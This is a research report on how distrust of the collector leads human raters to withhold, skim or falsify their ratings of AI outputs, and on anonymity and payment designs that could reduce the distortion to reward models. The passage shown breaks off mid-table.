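# Collecting honest human ratings of AI outputs from raters who distrust the collector

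## What ratings are for and how distrust spoils them

Developers of large language models use human ratings to teach a model which answers people want, and to check whether a new model is better than the last. A rating is one person's judgement of something the model wrote. In this report, the rater is the person who gives the rating, paid or unpaid, and the collector is the organisation that gathers it, together with any contractor acting for it. Ratings work only if raters report what they think, and a rater who distrusts the collector may have reasons not to. An honest answer might lose them future work, or tie their name to an opinion they would rather keep private. Research on the problem is scattered across machine learning, survey methodology, privacy theory and economics, and little of it studies distrustful raters directly.

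### From ratings to a trained model

A preference rating records which of two or more outputs the rater thinks is better. A quality rating gives a single output a score, commonly from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that developers mostly train on preferences and keep scores as supporting information. People find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, which is much of the reason the method works. On some rating screens, raters also mark how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers usually reduce this to a winner and a loser before training. They can also turn quality ratings into preferences by pairing a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one to the same prompt.

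Training has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference ratings on its outputs and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts, as a single number, how much people will like a given answer to a prompt. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Raters influence this last step only through the reward model, so any error it has learned from their ratings carries over into the finished language model.

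Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference counts. To fit a reward model, the developer runs the formula backwards, starting with the raters' choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most probable. If 73 of 100 raters picked A, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Real data have fewer ratings per pair. Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that the standard procedure treats one rating per pair as enough, so there is no second rating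 to expose an odd answer.

Much of this feedback now comes from AI models instead of people. Academic studies get comparable results with AI-generated preferences, according to Lambert, but the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind collecting ratings: the rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining ratings recovers the truth when raters disagree. They doubt the first two because people often answer questions on which they have no settled view. Distrust undermines the second assumption in a different way, because a rater may have a clear preference and decide not to report it.

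### Three ways a rating can fail

Withholding means skipping an item, refusing to answer or declining to take part. A careless rating is one given without real judgement. Falsification means knowingly reporting a judgement other than one's own, usually one the rater expects the collector to approve of.

These affect a reward model quite differently. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters really prefer answer A, the other 40 prefer B, and 20 of the 100 misbehave.

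| What the 20 raters do | Ratings for A and B | Share for A | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly, like the rest | 60 and 40 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Skip (12 who prefer A, 8 who prefer B) | 48 and 32 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Click at random (same mix) | 58 and 42 | 58% | 0.32 |
| Skip (all 20 prefer B) | 60 and 20 | 75% | 1.10 |
| Report A (all 20 prefer B) | 80 and 20 | 80% | 1.39 |

If raters in both camps stay silent at the same rate, the collector only loses some data. Random clicking pulls the fitted difference towards zero but leaves the right answer ahead. If 20 people from just one camp stay silent, the fitted difference more than doubles. If those 20 give false ratings instead, it more than triples.

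In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe the careless rater in two ways. The first is a rater who judges properly some of the time and otherwise picks at random. The second is a rater for whom every score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks by the same factor, so that a difference of 1 might count as only 0.5 and the better answer wins 62% of the time instead of 73%. If the collector shuffles the sides, a rater who always clicks the left-hand answer is no worse than one who picks at random. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, error favouring one position is equivalent for training purposes to error that affects both positions equally.

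Reward models tolerate a fair amount of careless rating. Wu trained two of them on a public set of preference ratings after swapping winner and loser in a random share of the pairs. The average score gap between winning and losing answers halved when 16% of pairs were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. A rater who answers at random still gives their honest answer half the time, so those figures correspond to about a third and two thirds of all ratings being careless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of the labels random still got 80% on a standard benchmark, compared with 53% (close to chance) when every label was random.

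In Wu's experiment, swapping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy, the share of comparisons it gets right, by only 0.9 percentage points, so a collector who watches accuracy alone would probably not notice the errors. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model changed its verdict on 40% of pairs if the swaps fell on the closest calls, and on 23% if they fell on the clearest ones. Raters who skim are most likely to make mistakes on close calls. As the labels got noisier, the scores also tracked answer length more closely, so the noise did more than make the scores less precise.

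Real raters' errors may not cancel out either. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Raters who contradicted themselves more gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is doubtful that carelessness was the cause, since people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. Whatever the cause, the assumption that random errors cancel out needs testing in each dataset before anyone relies on it.

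A missing rating looks the same whatever caused it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem where a developer learns from whether users copy an answer. Users copy an answer only if they like it and bother to act. They copy good factual answers into their notes but hardly ever copy a conversational reply, however much they enjoyed it, so a reward model that counts "not copied" as "disliked" will score conversational replies too low. Wang and colleagues correct for this by jointly estimating the chance that a user likes an answer and the chance that a user who likes it will act. The correction is exact only if those estimates are right, and they tested it on simulated silence. The silence they studied came from habit. Fear makes the problem worse, because a fearful rater's chance of staying silent may depend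 on the opinion the collector wants to learn.

Falsified ratings bias the results in a particular direction, and collecting more ratings does not remove that bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the algebra for raters whose judgement shifts under stress, and the same algebra holds for raters who change their answers out of fear. If a fraction f of ratings comes from affected raters, and each of those ratings is δ more likely to favour output A, the overall share for A rises by f × δ. With a fifth of ratings affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, the share rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the fitted score difference rises from 0 to about 0.12.

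The last training step can magnify even a three-point lean among the raters. In the idealised case, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, that factor is 3.3, so two answers that the model would have given equally often now split about 77 to 23. Collecting ten times as many ratings would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong 53%.

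Shared working conditions can also make ratings less informative by making them correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Their numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured that correlation in rating work, but people who work for the same contractor are likely to hear the same rumours about it.

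Raters can have motives besides fear for falsifying their ratings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers raters who misreport to pull the finished model towards their own beliefs and goals.

### What an honest answer costs the rater

Liu and colleagues treat rating as a bargain in which the rater weighs pay against effort and the collector cannot see how much effort went in. A rater who distrusts the collector weighs pay against both the effort of reading and the harm they fear from answering truthfully.

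Suppose an item pays $1.00 and reading it properly takes effort worth 30 cents. The rater thinks an honest answer has a 2% chance of leading to a $20 loss, say through losing access to later work, which is an expected loss of 40 cents. An honest rating therefore nets 100 − 30 − 40 = 30 cents. Reading the item and then giving the safe answer avoids that risk and nets 70 cents. Clicking without reading nets the most, an average of 80 cents if the collector catches it and withholds pay 20% of the time.

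The collector can change two of these numbers. It can catch more careless clicking, for instance by mixing in questions with known answers, called golden questions, and it can reduce the harm the rater fears. The table shows the rater's net gain, in cents, with each change alone and with both.

| Feared chance of loss | Careless clicking caught | Honest answer | Read, then safe answer | Click without reading |
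|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 30 | 70 | **80** |
| 2% | 40% | 30 | **70** | 60 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 68 | 70 | **80** |
| 0.1% | 40% | 68 | **70** | 60 |

The second row should worry a collector most. Stricter checking has made the rater read every item, but the rater still has no reason to tell the truth. A rater who used to make random errors through carelessness now understands the items and falsifies the ratings, so the errors become systematic. Systematic error is usually worse for a reward model, but the quality checks will show an improvement.

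Doing both leaves honesty only two cents behind the safe answer. It still trails because a rater who reads and then falsifies does the same reading as an honest one and passes the same attention checks, but avoids the feared harm. Detection deters carelessness, but only lowering the feared harm or rewarding the truth itself deters informed falsification. The reward has to exceed whatever fear remains, so it must be more than 40 cents an item in the first two rows but only more than 2 cents in the last two. Lowering fear first therefore greatly reduces the reward needed. Paying for truth is awkward when nobody knows the right answer. Peer prediction tries to solve this problem by paying raters based on a statistical comparison of their reports with those of others.

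The example leaves out many people's dislike of lying. A rater who would give up three cents to avoid lying would answer honestly in the last row. It also leaves out aversion to risk. For a risk-averse rater, a small chance of losing $20 is worse than losing 40 cents. In every case, the harm that matters is the harm the rater expects, even if the collector would never cause it, though some of these fears have documented grounds.

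Skipping an item brings no pay and no harm, so a paid rater does better to give the safe answer in every row. A volunteer who fears any harm from an honest answer does better to skip the item, since there is no pay to lose. Distrust is therefore more likely to lead paid raters to falsify their answers and unpaid raters to withhold them.

### Who the raters are

Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the ratings behind the most popular models, often through data vendors that stand between the developer and the rater. Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. These workers have income at stake. If a platform can withhold pay or close an account, the feared loss in the example can be far larger than the price of an item,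 and the worker may not know which answers put them at risk.

Developers hire experts when the judgement needs specialist knowledge. In the tests of chemical and biological risk for the same models, Anthropic used panels that included domain experts, who scored the model's help against standard rubrics. An expert probably depends less on any one contract than a platform worker does, but is easier to identify and has a professional reputation to protect. An expert who dissents on a panel of five has very little anonymity.

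Users of a product usually rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. By rating honestly they may lose privacy, though not wages, because the collector can receive the conversation along with the rating. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), published for Claude Opus 5, states that chats may be used in training when a user reports feedback through the thumbs buttons. Someone who has just asked about an illness or a dispute at work therefore has a reason not to rate the answer, which would leave the collector with fewer ratings of such conversations.

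Members of affected communities, such as speakers of a minority language or patients with a particular condition, have a stake in how the model will treat people like them, and pay may hardly matter to them. They may fear that candid ratings will serve a system that works against their community, and some will refuse to take part for that reason. Those who do take part have more reason than platform workers to care what the finished model does, and so more reason to skew their answers to influence it.

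## Finding out what raters fear and how it changes their answers

A collector needs to know what harm raters expect before it designs the rating process, because different fears need different remedies. Hiding names will not reassure a rater who worries about suspension, and better pay may not win over one who objects to what the model is for. But the raters who distrust the collector most are the least likely to tell it what they fear.

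### Drawing up the list

Interviews give the most detail, provided that someone other than the collector runs them and keeps the names. One example is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, they tested a questionnaire on union members, posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks. They surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them by video for about an hour each. Most stayed anonymous in the published text because of the risk of retaliation. People with grievances are probably more likely to answer a union's survey, so the percentages may be too high for raters in general.

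Workers also discuss clients among themselves, often in public. Turker Nation is a forum for people who work on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. *Being A Turker* (Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2014) used posts there to find out how members decide which clients and jobs are worth their time. *Taking A HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed 437 comments by MTurk workers on the platform's participation agreement and identified rejected work as a major risk. Bad task design, unclear instructions, technical errors and malicious clients could all lead to unfair rejections, and workers had little recourse. They protected themselves by swapping information, choosing low-risk tasks and avoiding clients who were new or had a bad reputation. A new collector therefore starts out distrusted, whatever its intentions, and the most cautious raters may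 never open its tasks.

To find out how common each fear is, the collector can add anonymous questions to a pilot. Soneson, Fazel and colleagues (2025), in *Are Adolescents Sensitive About Sensitive Data?*, asked such questions at the end of a health survey in English schools. Students could tick any of five worries about privacy and data use. For each one they ticked, a follow-up question asked whether it had prevented them from answering "100% accurately", with the options yes, no and prefer not to say. The researchers asked about accuracy because a question about dishonesty sounds like an accusation. A collector could adapt this format to ratings by asking the same follow-up question about each worry.

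| Fear | Statement the rater can tick |
|---|---|
| Being identified | I was worried that someone could link my ratings to me |
| Losing pay or work | I was worried that an unusual rating could cost me pay or future tasks |
| Data reaching third parties | I was worried that other companies would get my ratings or personal data |
| Serving ends the rater opposes | I was worried about what my ratings would help to build |

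Yang Wang of Syracuse University surveyed 435 MTurk workers about privacy and used finer categories: information collection, processing, dissemination, invasion and deceptive practices. These would help a collector split up the first and third rows, but they cover only privacy, and a rater with complete privacy can still fear for their income.

People's stated fears predict their behavior imperfectly. Brown, Heggeness and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census*, point out that someone who objects to a question in a focus group may still answer it in the census, and that people are probably even worse at predicting what others will do. In one survey in Providence, Rhode Island, 75% of men and 83% of women agreed that many people would be afraid to take part in a census that asked about citizenship. This shows that the fear was widely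 known about, but not how many people would stay away.

### Tracking, face scans and shared data

Raters who fear being identified, or fear that their data will reach other companies, can cite a current legal dispute. On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, the US company that runs the rating platform Outlier, under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 freelancers, who write prompts and rank answers for customers including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The group sent one complaint each to the authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands, and two to Austria's. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each complaint is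 on behalf of an individual worker.

The main allegation concerns trackers, software that sends details of a person's activity on a website to another company. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that, for the Dutch complaint, a capture of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google, Fullstory and others. It also reports that noyb alleges in the French complaint that Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, puts the total at up to 19 trackers and adds that DiPLab, a Paris-based research group, found that the resulting file could be rebuilt into a video replaying a whole work session.

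If DiPLab is right, anyone with that file could see every rating a worker gave, how long they hesitated and which answers they changed before submitting. Removing names from the finished dataset would not change this separate record.

The other two grievances are about identity checks and access to data. Workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification firm. noyb says the checks are invasive and workers have to repeat them without being told why. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaints also describe four people who asked Outlier for their personal data between December 2025 and May 2026 and never heard back.

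Scale AI told Reuters on 28 October that the allegations in the complaints were "unfounded and inaccurate", and that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential project information and pay people accurately. A spokesperson also described a separate tool that records time and screen activity on some projects, which contributors opt into and switch on themselves. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) noted on 3 November that regulators had not yet established wrongdoing.

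According to its own privacy policy, Scale and providers such as Persona may collect selfies, images of government ID and audio or video recordings, both at sign-up and periodically afterwards. Regulators will have to decide whether the company's practices are lawful, but a rater deciding how candid to be probably cares more that the company has their face and legal name on file. Their consent may not reassure them much if they had to give it to get paid work.

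Monitoring can also prompt the evasion it is meant to catch. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) draws on Reddit posts and interviews with workers in a range of sectors. Workers complained that they knew little about how the monitoring systems worked, and some responded with technological hacks. A rater who suspects that the collector times every item could, for example, leave an item open for a minute before clicking at random.

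### Pay, secrecy and unwelcome uses

There is stronger evidence that raters fear losing work, at least among the people AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended (described in the text as "nearly a quarter", so one of the two is wrong), and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. Only 14% thought their employer had made the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear, while half found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. A former Outlier worker described being suspended for three months for violating community guidelines. The only explanation was what looked like a template email, and the suspension ended when a manager stepped in. Another worker said a colleague with close to $1,000 in an account lost access to it for two years.

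These losses are much larger than the $20 in the earlier example, where a 2% chance of losing it took 40 cents off the value of an honest rating. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435 a week, so a three-month suspension would lose them about $5,700. If a rater thinks an honest answer has even a 1 in 14,000 chance of causing such a suspension, the expected loss is again 40 cents. A rater who doesn't know what triggers a suspension can hardly rule out odds that small.

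Raters also skip items for reasons other than fear. More than 60% of respondents said they escalate or skip tasks at least occasionally because the allotted time is too short, and 33% said they do so frequently every week. A collector who treats every skipped item as a sign of distrust will overestimate how much distrust there is.

Secrecy makes the fears harder to dispel and to study. Workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that non-disclosure agreements stop them describing their work in detail, even on a CV. One had labelled satellite images without knowing what they were for. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, cites a 2024 Intercept Brasil investigation into a platform used by Google that had required workers to waive their right to collective legal action. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) notes that foreign workers often hold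 visas that tie them to one employer, which discourages them from discussing their conditions. For that study, researchers obtained employment contracts through GDPR access requests. Such requests are useful for checking workers' accounts against documents, but they depend on companies answering.

The remaining fear is that ratings will be used for purposes the rater opposes. Among AWU-CWA and TechEquity's respondents, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. One had rated AI outputs on tasks that were themselves about rating AI. Respondents also worried about uses such as disinformation (74%), surveillance (54%) and the suppression of free speech (47%).

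Privacy protections do not address this fear, because the rater objects to what an accurate rating will be used for. Raters who think accurate ratings will put them out of work have a motive to give inaccurate ones, even if nobody could trace them. The findings contain no sign that respondents were doing this, and many took pride in their work. But respondents were unlikely to admit to deliberately giving bad ratings in a survey run by a union.

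### What fear does to survey answers

The strongest evidence that a worrying question changes behaviour comes from randomised trials of census forms. Brown and colleagues discuss two trials that tested the effect of asking for a Social Security number, which US government agencies and employers use to identify people. In the first, Dillman and colleagues sent some households a questionnaire with the request and others one without it. The request lowered the mail response rate by 3.4 percentage points overall, and by 6.2 points in areas where few people had posted back the 1990 census. In the second, run during the 2000 census, the request lowered response by 2.1 points in high-response areas and 2.7 points in low-response areas.

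The forms were assigned at random, so the request itself must have caused these drops. The trials cannot distinguish people who feared what the government would do with the number from people who found the question rude or tiresome. In both trials, the effect was larger in places where people were already less willing to respond.

Brown and colleagues wanted to predict the effect of asking about citizenship but had no time for a trial. Instead, they compared response rates among households that received two forms in 2010: the census, which had 10 questions and none about citizenship, and the American Community Survey, which had 75 questions, including citizenship. Response to the longer form was 8.9 percentage points lower among all-citizen households and 20.7 points lower among households that might include a noncitizen. After adjusting for differences such as income and household size,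 the researchers attributed 8.8 points of the gap between the two groups to the citizenship question, or 8.0 points once they updated the figures to 2017.

That estimate assumes that nothing else about the long form put off the second group more than the first. Those households made up 28% of the total, so an 8-point drop among them would lower overall response by about 2.2 points. The 8-point prediction was probably too high, because the Census Bureau's own randomised test in 2019 found no significant overall drop, only small ones in some areas, including those with more noncitizens.

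Some people who did return the form skipped the citizenship question or gave an answer that conflicted with government records. Respondents left citizenship blank for 4.4% of recorded noncitizens and 0.4% of recorded citizens. Their answers conflicted with the records for 39.7% of recorded noncitizens and 0.4% of recorded citizens. On age, a less sensitive subject, the conflict rates were much closer, at 6.4% for noncitizens and 4.6% for citizens.

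The 39.7% figure may overstate the share who lied, because the records can lag behind when someone becomes a citizen. But if only a tenth of those conflicts were deliberate, false answers would be about as common as blank ones, and a collector who counts only skipped items could miss half of the problem.

Soneson and colleagues asked students directly about their worries and their answers, and analysed responses from 17,729 of them, aged about 11 to 18, at 77 English schools and colleges. The survey collected no identifying information, yet 46% of students reported at least one of five worries. The most common was that an adult at school would see their answers (31%), followed by not believing that the survey was confidential (21%).

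The researchers then checked whether worried students were more likely to leave items blank in three sensitive sets of questions. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds that students with and without each worry left at least one item blank, after adjusting for gender, school stage and ethnicity. A ratio above 1 means students with the worry had higher odds of leaving a blank, and a dash means there was no statistically significant difference.

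| Worry | Maltreatment | Disordered eating | Depression and anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult at school would see the answers | 1.37 | 1.23 | – |
| Friends or peers would see them | – | – | – |
| Someone at home would see them | – | – | 0.76 |
| The survey was not really confidential | 1.28 | – | 0.81 |
| How the answers would be used | 1.30 | – | – |

Nine of the 15 comparisons show no clear difference, and in two, worried respondents left fewer questions unanswered. Worry alone was therefore a poor predictor of whether someone would leave a question unanswered. In the four comparisons where worried respondents left more unanswered, the questions were mostly about maltreatment, and an honest answer to those might have led an adult to step in.

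Students' reports of their own accuracy were more informative. Of those with a worry, 29% said it had stopped them from answering fully accurately, or 46% if "prefer not to say" counts as a yes. In all but one comparison, students who reported inaccuracy were more likely to leave questions unanswered than worried students who did not, and the significant odds ratios ranged from 1.53 to 3.38. The highest was for maltreatment questions among students worried about someone at home. That worry alone was not linked to unanswered maltreatment questions, so a pilot that asked only what people feared would have missed the association.

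Worried students also reported more depression, disordered eating and maltreatment. The study cannot show which caused which, but if worried students' answers were missing or distorted, these problems would look rarer than they are. The odds of reporting a worry were 2.5 times as high for girls as for boys, and 5.7 times as high for gender-diverse students. But the most fearful group is not always the least honest. Among worried students, those who were gender-diverse were less likely than boys to say that they had answered inaccurately.

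These figures leave out anyone who refused the survey or gave up before the last page, where the questions about worries appeared. About 11,500 students probably did not reach that page, many perhaps for lack of time. The survey also had no question about which answers were inaccurate or in what way, so an "inaccurate" answer could be a blank, a random tick or a lie.

### How far the results apply to ratings

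No published study appears to have measured how distrust of the collector changes people's ratings of AI outputs. Research on raters usually looks at effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), for instance, models a rater who chooses a quality level between 0 and 1 in response to a contract, and it explicitly does not assume bad intentions. Ghafouri and colleagues blame unsettled views and different readings of the same question rather than distrust.

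The closest direct evidence is *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a survey of MTurk workers about labelling language data. The workers reported frequently lying on demographic questions. They are the kind of people who rate AI outputs, though their lies were about themselves and not about the text they labelled. Such lies will still put some raters in the wrong group when a collector compares how different groups rate the same answer. The workers also preferred reliable, reasonable pay to very high but uncertain pay, which fits the fear of losing income.

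Surveys mostly ask people for facts about themselves, whereas many ratings reveal almost nothing about the rater. Few people are likely to be afraid of choosing the better of two recipes. Raters reveal much more when they rate answers about abortion, a government or the collector's own conduct. Fear should therefore affect a minority of items, as it did in the school survey, and averaging over all items could hide its effect.

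Unlike survey respondents, paid raters also usually lose money when they skip a question. Fear that would lead a survey respondent to leave a blank may therefore lead a paid rater to give a false rating, so the drops in response above could understate how much distrust distorts paid ratings.

A rough calculation shows that false answers can distort results more than lower participation does. Suppose that 30% of raters are wary of the collector and that 30% of them prefer answer A, compared with 60% of everyone else. The true share for A is 51%. If 70% of people normally take part and participation among the wary falls by 8 percentage points, as in the citizenship study, the measured share rises to just under 52%. If everyone takes part but 29% of the wary always choose A because it looks safer, the share rises to 57%. The 29% is the share of worried students who admitted to any inaccuracy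 at all, so it probably overstates the rate of false answers in a school survey. We don't know whether it is also too high for people whose income depends on the collector.

The surveys are least helpful for understanding raters who oppose the model's purpose. The closest comparison is the 12% of students who worried about how their answers would be used. Of these, 22% said the worry had made their answers less accurate, the lowest rate for any of the five worries. That rate may not apply to raters who fear the model will replace them, since the students faced no such threat from a school health survey.

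## Limiting what the collector can see and do

The collector could connect a confidential rating to the rater's name but promises not to reveal who gave it, while nobody can connect an anonymous rating to a name. Several arrangements fall between these two, differing in how many people a rater has to trust and how much the rater can check rather than take on trust.

### Five ways to keep names and ratings apart

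The table runs from the protection that requires the most trust to the one that requires the least.

| Protection | Who could still link a rating to a name | What the rater can check |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of confidentiality | Anyone at the collector with access, a hacker, or a court | Only the wording |
| Deleting identifiers | The same people until deletion, and afterwards anyone with a backup | Almost nothing without an outside auditor |
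| Splitting names and ratings between two organisations | The two together, or a court with power over both | Whether the rating page asks for a name or login |
| Independent intermediary that releases only totals | The intermediary | Who runs and funds it, and what it publishes |
| Never collecting the link | Nobody, from the records alone | What the form or page asks for |

Even an honest collector may be unable to keep a promise of confidentiality, because a court can order it to hand over records. A promise that states this limit is less reassuring, but the collector can keep it. Presser (1994) discusses informed consent and confidentiality in a survey designed for use in litigation. *Informed Consent, Confidentiality and the Law* criticises a policy of "limited confidentiality" that Simon Fraser University in Canada adopted after a conflict between research ethics and the law.

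Deleting names is not enough if other identifiers remain. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) describes how a worker's Amazon Mechanical Turk ID also identified their account elsewhere on Amazon. A web search for the ID could lead to the worker's product reviews and then to their name, yet researchers had published such IDs in papers. The collector also has to delete emails from workers, server logs and the kind of tracking data at issue in the noyb complaints.

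For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), an outside vendor recruited the raters and kept their details, and the researchers received only annotations with codes in place of names. This would reassure raters who worry about the developer but do little for those who worry about the vendor, which controls their work and can suspend them. A vendor that depends on the developer for business may also find it hard to refuse a request for names.

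An intermediary that releases only totals can still supply what a standard reward model needs, since "73 for A, 27 for B" is as useful for training as the 100 separate ratings. But developers often collect just one rating per pair of outputs, and a total from one rater reveals that person's rating. The intermediary would have to require a minimum of perhaps ten raters per pair, which means collecting ten times as many ratings for the same number of pairs. It must also avoid publishing totals just before and just after one person joins, since subtracting one from the other would reveal the newcomer's answer.

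In a postal survey, the researcher can avoid linking answers to names by asking each respondent to return an unmarked questionnaire and, separately, a postcard with an ID number. The postcard shows who has replied but not what they said. Some people send back only one of the two, and others return two questionnaires without anyone noticing. Respondents can look for an identifying code on a paper questionnaire, but raters using a web page can't see whether the server keeps the internet address that arrives with every rating.

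### Paying raters without learning their answers

Paid work makes anonymity harder, because somebody needs to know whom to pay. One solution is to pay by one-time code. Suppose a developer wants 500 people to compare 40 pairs of answers each, for $20 a person, and a university acts as the intermediary.

1. The university checks each rater's identity and payment details. It hands out 500 single-use entry codes without recording who gets which.
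2. The rater types the entry code into the developer's rating page, which has no login and no trackers.
3. The developer stores the 40 ratings under the entry code and marks the code as used.
4. The page shows a payment code, drawn at random from a list that the university also holds. The developer doesn't record which entry code it went with.
5. The rater sends the payment code to the university, which crosses it off and pays $20. Each month the university sends the developer one bill for all the codes it has paid.

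The developer ends up with 20,000 ratings without names, and the university has only the 500 names. The weak points are steps 1 and 4, where raters must trust someone not to keep a list. If either organisation secretly kept one, the two could combine their records and name every rater.

A cryptographic method called a blind signature removes that weakness. The rater's device generates the payment code, scrambles it, and sends it to the developer. The developer signs it without being able to read it, and the device unscrambles the result into a valid, signed code that the developer has never seen. The university can issue entry codes in the same way. Raters can't easily check the mathematics, but outside experts can inspect the software that runs on the raters' devices.

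Timing can still identify raters. If one rater finishes at 3 a.m. and claims payment five minutes later, the two records are easy to match, so raters should claim in weekly batches. They also need a relay that hides their internet address from the developer. Every code must be worth the same amount, because a bonus for particular answers would reveal something about how the rater answered.

This arrangement also eases raters' fear of losing work, since a developer can't suspend someone it can't identify. The developer could still withhold payment codes for a batch of ratings it dislikes, so the contract should guarantee a code to everyone who finishes.

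The drawback of anonymity is that raters may take less care. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) point out in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* that although people admit to more bad behaviour when they are anonymous, this doesn't prove their answers are more accurate. The developer can throw out a careless batch of ratings but can't keep the same person out of the next round.

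### What still leaks

Raters' comments can reveal who they are. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, including 125 with scientists, after removing the scientists' names and publication titles. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available language models with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works, and in some cases to a single person. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also confirmed six matches, though nobody outside the two projects can tell whether they are the same six. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), an AI agent named 11 of the 125 scientists, but two of those identifications didn't fit the transcripts, and the number of correct ones is uncertain.

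Those interviews were much longer than a typical comment on a rating, and people were identified largely from the descriptions of their research. But a nurse who writes that her ward stopped using a drug in March also narrows down who she could be. Distinctive phrasing could link a rater's comments to each other or to public posts. The collector can replace the comment box with a list of reasons to tick, or ask the intermediary to summarise comments before passing them on.

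A rare combination of traits can also identify a rater. Six age bands, three genders, ten regions and four levels of education make 720 combinations, so many of the 500 raters in the example would have a combination that no other rater shares. The collector should ask for fewer traits and use broader categories. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that questions about people's online preferences were very useful for predicting their ratings, and less invasive than extensive demographic questions.

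Someone who knows how a colleague rated a few distinctive items could also find the rest of that colleague's ratings, because all 40 are stored under one entry code. Storing each rating separately would prevent this, but then nobody could spot a batch of careless ratings.

*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) showed that people can sometimes tell from a model whether particular preference data helped to train it. The risk was greater when developers trained the model directly on preferences than when they used a separate reward model. Such a test doesn't name the rater, so it matters most when the rater also wrote the prompt or when someone already suspects who gave the rating.

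Randomised response sometimes changes a rating at random before the collector receives it, so a leaked rating reveals less. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) analyses this method.

### Do promises and privacy change what people report?

Promises of confidentiality do less than a collector might hope. In *Confidentiality assurances and response* (1995), Singer, von Thurn and Miller combined the results of earlier experiments and found that stronger assurances had no general effect on survey response, though they improved it slightly when the questions were sensitive. Dillman, Singer and Clark sent census forms to 30,000 households with one of two prominent assurances, and response rates did not differ significantly between the two. Telling people that the law required a reply did increase completion.

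A trial by Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, directly tested the effect of privacy. They posted a 25-page questionnaire to 324 men who had served in the US forces during the 1990–91 Gulf War and had applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress. It covered sexual assault, childhood abuse, combat and mental health. It came from a medical centre of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which pays those benefits, so the men, like paid raters, were answering an organisation with some power over their income.

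The researchers randomly assigned each man to one of three privacy conditions and to a payment of $10 or $20. In the least private condition, the questionnaire had a visible ID code on the front. In the second, only the envelope had a code, and staff separated it from the questionnaire on arrival. The third used the unmarked questionnaire and separate postcard.

| | Code on questionnaire | Code on envelope | Separate postcard |
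|---|---|---|---|
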